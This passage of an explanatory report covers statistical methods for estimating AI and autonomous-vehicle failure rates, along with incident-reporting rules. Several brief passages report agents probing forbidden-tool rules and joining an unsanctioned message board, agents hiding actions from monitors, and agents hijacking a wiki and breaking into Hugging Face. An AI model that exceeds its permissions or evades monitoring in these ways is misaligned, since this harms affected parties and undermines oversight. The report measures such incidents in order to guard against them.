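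They also carry the uncertainty through the calculation. A change in harm per unit of exposure depends on four estimates, harm and exposure in each of two years. If each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the errors are independent, the change could be wrong by a factor of 9. A fivefold fall would then be compatible with no fall. Errors that are the same in both years cancel, so trends are more reliable than levels as long as reporting habits don't change.

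Incident counts can shift suddenly. The AI Incident Database had two entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which covered thousands of events. Six of the 2025 entries describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and three are composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Most of the increase in events presumably comes from the composite accounts.

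### Bounds for unreported incidents

Without an estimate of what fraction of incidents are reported, a database gives only a minimum count. With 40 reports of harmful tool errors, at least 40 occurred, so at least 0.01% of the 400,000 runs ended in one.

The bounds become useful when the analyst can give a plausible range for the reporting probability. Suppose the analyst is confident that between 15% and 60% of misuse events and between 2% and 10% of tool errors reach the database. The 60 misuse reports then imply 100 to 400 events, and the 40 tool-error reports imply 400 to 2,000. These ranges are wide, but they show that misuse is at most as common as tool error. Chance makes this conclusion a little less certain, because a count of 40 could easily have been 30 or 50.

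To estimate a range for the reporting probability, a company could check how many of the failures in a random sample of its own logs are in the database. If one of 20 tool errors is there, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The 40 reports could then represent as few as 160 events or more than 30,000. Small samples measure low reporting probabilities worst, and dividing by a low probability has the greatest effect on the estimated number of events.

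Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the total number of incidents from two databases. If one has 60 incidents, the other has 50 and 20 are in both, then the second database contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there are 150 in total. However, the method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers will share more incidents than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues rejected this approach for their registry because its source channels overlap and were not a random sample. Incidents that never become public can't appear in either database, so the overlap can't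 be used to estimate how many of them there are.

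## Autonomous vehicles: failure records with mileage

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California have had to report their failures, including those the press never covered, and how far each car drove. Analysts can therefore calculate the failure rate per mile and track it over time. Incident databases don't allow this because they lack a denominator such as mileage.

### Disengagements and collisions

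A disengagement is a switch from autonomous to manual driving. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, it counts if the car's technology has failed or if safety requires the test driver to take over. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), companies had to file an annual report giving the date, place and cause of each disengagement, the car's identity number, and the autonomous miles each car drove each month. They also had to report collisions within ten days.

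A disengagement does not always mean a crash or a failure. The driver may take over in time to prevent a crash, or out of caution when the car would have coped. Pan and colleagues point out in their paper on reliability engineering that a car can also behave dangerously without anyone taking over, in which case there is no disengagement to report.

The annual release from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But the state is abandoning disengagement reports under new rules, which it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included precautionary and routine interventions and did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies must instead report takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction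 or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Other new measures, listed in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, include hard braking and immobilized cars.

### Mileage as exposure

A car goes back to autonomous driving after a disengagement, so Hong, Min and colleagues use a recurrent-event model. The expected number of disengagements per day for car i on day t is

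λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the disengagement rate per thousand miles on that day. If λ₀ is 0.1 and a car drives 200 miles a day, the expected number of disengagements is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per day, or 0.6 in a 30-day month. A parked car has an intensity of zero, so a day in the garage does not count as evidence of reliability. If λ₀ is constant, its best estimate is the number of disengagements divided by the distance driven, in thousands of miles.

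The model assumes that doubling the mileage doubles the number of disengagements. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption but notes that another function of mileage could replace xᵢ(t). A different function might be needed if the cars with the most miles drive them on easy motorway routes.

With reliable cause labels, each cause k can have its own rate:

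λᵢₖ(t) = λ₀ₖ(t) × xᵢ(t).

The total intensity is the sum over causes. Suppose that a company's cars drive 1 million miles in one year and 3 million in the next:

| Cause | Year 1 | Year 2 | Rate per 1,000 miles, year 1 | Rate per 1,000 miles, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fault | 60 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Planning fault | 30 | 90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The counts of perception and planning faults both rise, and planning faults grow from a third of the total to half. But the rate of perception faults per mile halves, while the rate of planning faults stays the same.

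### Four companies and 479 disengagements

Hong, Min and colleagues analysed disengagements from December 2017, when companies began to report exact dates, to November 2019. They chose four companies that had tested extensively from the 34 that reported any disengagements, and fitted several curves for λ₀(t) to each company's data. In the best standard curves, the rate per thousand miles fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI, while Zoox stayed at about 0.6. The size of Pony AI's fall is uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

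In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published a new analysis of the same 479 events, grouped by company and month. Their model for the expected number in month t is

expected = exp(α + βt) × miles,

so the rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month. The table combines the two studies, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Dispersion |
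|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5% to +1%) | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9% to −5%) | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20% to −6%) | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−4% to +5%) | 1.12 |

The last column measures overdispersion. If disengagements occurred independently at the fitted rate, the variance of the monthly counts would equal their mean, and the dispersion would be about 1. For Waymo, it is about twice that. Pan and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the dispersion, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. Its estimated slope of −0.021 is then well within the range expected by chance. The decline in the earlier Waymo curve is therefore not established, but the declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the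 correction.

Hong, Min and colleagues also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengage than others, by giving each car a frailty, the hidden multiplier used earlier for tasks. The estimated variance of the frailties was close to zero for all four companies. This doesn't conflict with the overdispersion, because a difficult new route or a faulty software release could raise disengagements across the whole fleet for a month without making one car worse than another. The test was weak for Cruise, whose cars averaged only half a disengagement each.

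Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high. Even the per-mile rates don't show which company was safer, because Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco and the data do not include road type or speed. Companies may also differ in how readily their drivers take over.

### Media reports against mandatory reports

California's mandatory collision reports also provide a check on incident databases. Abraham and colleagues found 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 media reports, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days. They compared the monthly counts with the state's reports from January 2019 on. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

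The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting one against the other by up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that delay is not the main reason for the mismatch. But a single shift cannot correct for delays that vary from one incident to the next, and six months is barely longer than the mean delay.

They then sorted each month of both series into the phases of their public-health scheme. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state received at least one collision report every month.

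A search for sudden changes in level found five in the collision reports and three in the media series, but only two appeared in both. The changes in the collision reports in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 had no match in the media series. Abraham and colleagues link these gaps to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise's operations. The Cruise explanation fits the August 2023 change poorly, because the accident that led Cruise to withdraw happened two months later, in October.

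Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scope rather than missed reports. The media series includes Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California, which don't have to appear in the state's records of autonomous testing. Still, a regulator who relied on the media series would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of media-reported incidents was flat while incidents per million miles seemed to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the counts reflect growth in driving rather than in risk. However, the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Dividing by mileage accounts for the amount of driving, but the rates remain uncertain because there are few incidents.

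### Federal crash reports

The United States also has a national reporting rule, which covers crashes rather than disengagements. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, applies to automated driving systems and to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Its third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the harm passed a threshold. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA has applied to extend the programme.

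Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts, like those in an incident database, lack the exposure data needed to calculate rates. An analyst can take mileage from a company's safety reports, but must check that the miles and the crashes cover the same vehicles, places and dates.

Even when reporting is mandatory, some companies' crashes are more likely to be reported than others'. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to tell it about them. This problem mainly affects driver-assistance systems, because most cars that have them are privately owned.

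The reporting thresholds have also changed. The latest amendment introduced a minimum amount of property damage for less severe crashes of automated vehicles. A crash involving a driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported just because the car was towed away, a change Consumer Reports objected to in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*. Reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars did not improve.

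### Why the causes remain hard to separate

Neither of the two studies of the 479 disengagements estimates a rate for each cause. The companies described causes, but in free text, so one company's "software discrepancy" might be another's "planning fault", and a vague description is a masked cause. In the federal data, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative and the software version, the fields an analyst would most need. Without the version, an analyst can't tell whether a change in λ₀(t) came from a software update, a move to easier roads or a new instruction to drivers.

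Driver takeovers create a deeper problem because they prevent anyone from seeing whether the system would have failed. Takeover and system failure are competing risks within each dangerous moment, but not over the car's lifetime, since the car drives on after each disengagement.

Suppose that in 1 million miles a car gets into 100 situations that would lead to a system failure if the driver did nothing. If drivers take over before 70 of the failures and after the other 30, the failure rate is 0.03 per thousand miles. More nervous drivers might take over before 90, which would lower the rate to 0.01 with the same car. California's old rule would count all 100 takeovers as disengagements in both cases. The new rule counts only takeovers that respond to a system failure. This excludes many false alarms, but it also excludes takeovers that prevented a failure, the competing event an analyst would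 need to interpret the rate. Replaying the moments before each takeover in a simulator could show what the car would have done, to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

Errors can also pass from one part of the driving system to another. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study modules that detect objects in camera images and laser scans, and a later module that works out where the objects are. A localization error is primary if it starts in the localization module and propagated if a detection error triggered it. The data do not label which is which. Their model gives localization errors the intensity

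λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ α × exp[−β(t − tⱼ)],

where λ⁰ is the rate of primary errors and the sum runs over the times tⱼ of earlier detection errors. Each detection error raises the intensity by α, and the effect fades at rate β. With two detection modules, each has its own α and β.

In an example with one detection module, λ⁰ = 0.1 per second, α = 0.3 and β = 1. One second after a single detection error, the propagated part of the localization error rate is 0.3 × e⁻¹ = 0.11 and the total rate is 0.21, so a localization error at that moment has a 52% chance of being propagated. Each detection error triggers α/β = 0.3 localization errors on average. If detection errors occur 0.2 times per second, they add 0.06 to the localization error rate, for a total of 0.16. Repairing the detector would then prevent 38% of localization errors, although a count by module would attribute all of them to localization.

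Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested the model in a driving simulator, where they injected detection errors at rates meant to imitate snow, rain and fog. They fitted it to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. It did about as well as models without propagation in constant weather, but was clearly more accurate when bad weather came and went. The test covered only the number of errors, so it doesn't show that the model classifies individual errors correctly. On a real road, fog could also disturb both stages directly, and a model that didn't account for fog might attribute the resulting errors to propagation.

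Disengagement reports contain only the last step in such a chain, when somebody takes over. A company would need time-stamped records from each module to estimate the earlier steps.

### What carries over to software agents

The formulas need little change for the booking agent. For example, xᵢ(t) could be the number of tool calls, in thousands, that copy i makes on day t, and λ₀ₖ(t) the number of double bookings per thousand calls. But Pan and colleagues, who recommend recurrent-event models for agents, found no public field data of this kind.

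Overdispersion will probably matter at least as much as it did for Waymo. When the booking service changes the format of its replies, every copy of the agent may start to fail on the same day. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would be far too confident about any trend. The propagation model could also help where one agent passes its work to another, since a wrong date from the first can cause the second to book the wrong ticket.

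The human observer is harder to reproduce. A test driver watches the road and can take over within seconds, and the takeover is recorded with a date even when no harm follows. Nobody watches most of the booking agent's calls, so a failure rate per call would leave out unnoticed double bookings.

Reporting duties are also easier to enforce for cars. Abraham and colleagues note that a small number of companies operate identifiable fleets under government permits, whereas anonymous users can copy and run deepfake software that no regulator can recall. Similarly, a company can count the calls made by agents it hosts, but not by agents that people run privately on downloaded models.

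Mileage is a useful measure of exposure to perception failures because a perception system can fail on any mile. Misuse has no good equivalent, because it can occur only when someone makes a malicious request, and those requests remain hard to count.

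## How much data are needed and what records must contain

Even with a good denominator, the number of failures limits how precisely a failure rate can be estimated. In the Californian data, Waymo's cars drove 28 times as far as Zoox's but had about four times as many disengagements (224 against 58). If disengagements happen independently, Waymo's rate per mile is about twice as precise as Zoox's.

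When failures are rare and independent, the variance of the failure count roughly equals its mean, so an estimate based on d failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√d, or 10% for 100 failures. If a cause has a cumulative incidence of 1%, an evaluator needs about 10,000 independent runs to see 100 failures from that cause, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

| Incidence of the cause | Runs for a 20% error (25 failures) | Runs for a 10% error (100 failures) |
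|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 500 |
| 5% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The precision of an estimate for one cause depends less on the total number of failures than on the number from that cause. The 200 booking runs contain 72 failures, but only 31 are misgeneralizations, so the estimate for misgeneralization has an error of about 18%. Its hazard at step 3 is estimated from just six failures, so the error there is about 41%. Showing how a hazard changes during a run therefore takes many failures. To estimate it within 10% at each of 20 steps, an evaluator would need 2,000 failures from that cause.

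Comparisons need large samples too. Suppose a safeguard cuts the incidence of a failure mode from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs nearly 5,000 runs with the safeguard and as many without it.

Testing where failures are likely requires fewer runs. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running more task cycles, feeding the system difficult or corrupted inputs, and imposing harsh conditions such as tool faults. Suppose the booking agent misgeneralizes on 20% of trips during a strike and never otherwise, and strikes affect 5% of trips. The overall incidence is 1%, but 500 runs during simulated strikes would produce about 100 misgeneralizations. The evaluator then multiplies the 20% by the 5% to estimate the overall incidence, so an error in the 5% causes a proportional error in the estimate.

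### Causes that never appeared

If a cause has probability p in each of n independent runs, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If none of 300 runs misgeneralizes, the incidence of misgeneralization could still be as high as about 1%.

The limit applies only to runs like those in the test. Suppose the 300 trips included no strikes, but strikes affect 5% of real trips and the agent misgeneralizes in half of those. The incidence in deployment is then 2.5%, well above the limit, and a larger test without strikes would make the limit more misleading. Pan and colleagues warn that a new prompt, model, tool or workflow can also invalidate earlier evidence, so the affected parts need new tests.

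The analyst also needs to count opportunities for each failure mode rather than runs. None of the 200 booking runs involved a malicious request, so n is zero for misuse and the data give no upper limit on its rate. Applying the rule of three to all 200 runs because none ended in misuse would wrongly give a limit of 1.5%.

The same reasoning applies to a study that Bouke discusses, which found no unauthorized tool call in 840 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.36% per run. But the test software blocked the forbidden tools, so, as Bouke points out, no violation could have appeared however often the agents tried. The study also found that agents probed the rules more often when they reasoned at maximum effort. In an OpenAI evaluation where agents could reach an improvised message board, participation rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest.

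### Repeated runs of one task

Both rules assume independent runs, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. If the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, then m runs of it carry the information of

m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. For ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 1/ρ, or two. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 runs should therefore spread them over many tasks:

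| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 20 | 50 | 39 |

Clustering also weakens the evidence from observing no failures of a given type. If the 300 runs without misgeneralization were ten runs on each of 30 tasks, they would be equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit on the misgeneralization rate would rise from 1% to about 5.5%.

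In real evaluations, an agent's runs of the same task can be substantially correlated. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR data, in which all of an agent's runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. In Zhao's frailty model the correlation rises with task length, so a single value of ρ is only an approximation.

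The effective sample size can also differ between causes. In the 200 booking runs, tool errors end 44% of runs on hard tasks and none on easy ones, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between runs of the same task. With five runs per task, the 200 runs provide about as much information on tool errors as 94 independent runs. They could provide more or less on misgeneralization.

Repeating tasks is still useful because it shows how much tasks differ, and because writing a new task usually costs more than rerunning an old one. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the most economical number of runs per task is √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ], which is three when ρ = 0.5 and c = 9.

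### Partial pooling

An evaluator with few failures per model can also borrow information from similar models. Partial pooling moves each model's estimate towards the average of the group:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across models, and σ is the standard error of one model's estimate. An estimate moves more when it is less precise.

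Suppose a company tests many models with 200 runs each. On average 4% of runs misgeneralize, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of each model's estimate is also about 1.4 points, so w is about one half. A model that misgeneralized in 8% of its runs therefore gets a pooled estimate of 6%, halfway between its own rate and the average. Pooling halves the average squared error across the models, as doubling the number of runs would without pooling.

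Pooling biases the estimates for unusual models toward the rate of the other models, which here count for about as much as another 200 runs at 4%. If a model's true rate is 8%, its pooled estimate from 200 runs will be 6% on average, and a model this dangerous is the one the company most needs to find. With 2,000 runs, the pooled estimate would average 7.6%. Pooling can also make a good model look worse. A model with no misgeneralizations in 200 runs gets an estimate of 2%, although its upper limit by the rule of three is 1.5%.

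Pooling may be reasonable for ten minor versions of one agent, but much less so for a model trained in a new way. Three or four models are also too few to estimate the between-model spread τ well, so the amount of pooling is largely a guess. Evaluators who pool should publish each model's own counts next to the pooled estimates.

### The minimum step record

Bouke proposes a record with one row for each step of each run. Most current evaluations lack several of its fields, and each field supports a particular estimate:

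| Field | What it contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, scenario, model and agent, and the task or team the run belongs to | Hazards for each model, and intervals that allow for clustering |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within its permissions | Separate hazards for possible and impossible tasks |
| Budget and disclosure | The steps allowed, and whether the agent knows the limit | Incidence up to that budget, and a judgement about whether it applies to others |
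| Step number | The position of the step in the run | The risk set at each step |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, out-of-scope effect, stop by a monitor, another ending, or continuation | The hazard and cumulative incidence of each ending |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect | Separate estimates of how often agents try and how often the boundary fails |
| Stop attempted | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software obeyed | The agent's tendency to stop, even when the software ignores it |
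| Monitor | Whether a monitor was absent, watched, or ended the run | The monitor's own hazard |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop after an out-of-scope effect | Transitions in a multi-state model |
| Terminal or censored | Whether the run ended or used up its budget | The survival function |
| Source | The location of the raw log | Checks by other people |

The 200 booking runs would fill 410 rows. Without the task identifier, an analyst would treat the runs as independent and report too narrow an interval. If the log did not mark the interrupted runs as censored, the estimated incidence of tool error would again be too low.

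The team identifier matters when several agents work together because their failures may not be independent. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect and they act independently, the chance that at least one causes one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If they share a weakness, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The monitor field also helps analysts avoid misreading the data. A monitor that only watches does not compete with the other endings, but if agents hide their actions from it, both attempts and effects will look rarer than they are.

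Bouke has mapped the record onto three public benchmarks and demonstrated it on one. The estimator's trial used a small local model and checked only that the code worked, so the record's performance in a large evaluation is still unknown.

The record has no field for the mechanism of a failure, so the travel example needs a cause field. This field should list every cause the labeller could not rule out and record who or what assigned the label. For a random sample of failures, it should also include the cause found by a better method, so that analysts can correct the other labels.

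If labellers mistake 20% of tool errors for something else, the validation sample needs about 64 known tool errors to estimate that rate within 10 percentage points. If tool errors make up only 10% of failures, a simple random sample would need about 640 failures to include that many. Evaluators can check fewer failures by sampling more heavily from those already labelled as tool errors, provided they record each failure's chance of selection so that analysts can reweight the results.

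Incident reports also need a field for exposure, the denominator of an incident rate. Bouke's list of fields for these reports covers the feasibility of the task, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, how the boundary failed, the number of agents, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. It doesn't include a measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish the number of deployed systems, task-hours or tool calls. These figures must cover the same version and period as the incidents.

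### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws on incident reporting concentrate on severe harm:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies now |
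| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect by mid-2026 |

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the obligations of their providers. These now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the classification rules apply. The European Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Forum wrote its timeline.

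The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. Its third draft also called for a root-cause analysis and a description of the chain of events that led to the incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) objected that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

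Without a common method, root-cause analyses from two companies can assign the same failure to different causes. Reporting forms do not solve this problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. On the Commission's form, reporters describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive causes to a final report. On an OECD form, they choose from categories such as intentional misuse, overreliance and human error, and state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. An analyst would get free text from one and overlapping categories from the other. The forms have fields in common for dates, the systems involved, causes and impact, but not for the amount of use.

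SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. None of the travel company's double bookings or missed meetings would qualify under either law, and the refund fraud almost certainly wouldn't either. We hope severe incidents are also rare, but a regulator with only five reports of one cause would estimate that cause's rate with a relative error of 45%, even if it knew the exposure.

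Some serious incidents may fall outside the rules too. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it was unclear which deadline applied because nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for a separate break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

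Regulators could ask companies for more data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It could also have asked for the number of agent runs, the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act lets the Commission's AI Office order access to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and require the company to retain data. The Commission must also publish voluntary guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, including a template, by September 2027. The template could include exposure and step records.

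### Confidentiality, cost and false precision

Companies have good reasons not to publish an agent's complete logs, which can contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. But the estimators can be calculated without the text of the logs. For the 200 booking runs, the number of runs at risk and the number ending in each way at each of three steps are enough to calculate every incidence. Bouke accepts such counts as a minimum when a developer can't release the full records, although counts alone are not enough to calculate intervals that allow for clustering. Investigators need much more to establish causes, including the agent's written reasoning and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what belongs in a report from what companies should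 keep and show investigators on request.

Sampling the runs without a known failure would cut the cost of keeping records with little loss of precision, because precision depends mostly on the failures. A company with 1 million runs and 1,000 known failures could keep the step records of every failure and a random 1% of the other runs, about 11,000 records. Each sampled run would count as 100 in the risk set. The sample would also help to reveal unnoticed failures. Automated monitors miss many problems. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Expert labelling costs more than keeping records. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per failure, and at that rate, checking 64 failures for each of two causes would take about 58 hours.

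The objection about false precision is harder to answer. If a form requires one cause for every failure, people will enter one even when nobody knows the cause, and the resulting table will look more reliable than it is. Bouke's two coders often disagreed about whether a task was feasible, and they agreed on what counted as a step in only 50% of a sample of evaluations. A mandatory field without an "unknown" option would make this worse by turning masked causes into misclassified ones.

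Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that follow-up reports link back to the first. Keeping the earlier answers would show how often the stated cause changes during an investigation. Forms can also separate logged events, such as an error message at step 2, from the reporter's view of why the run failed. Two companies could still both mark misgeneralization as a "known" cause while defining it differently, so the same labellers should code a sample of failures from both before anyone combines their counts.
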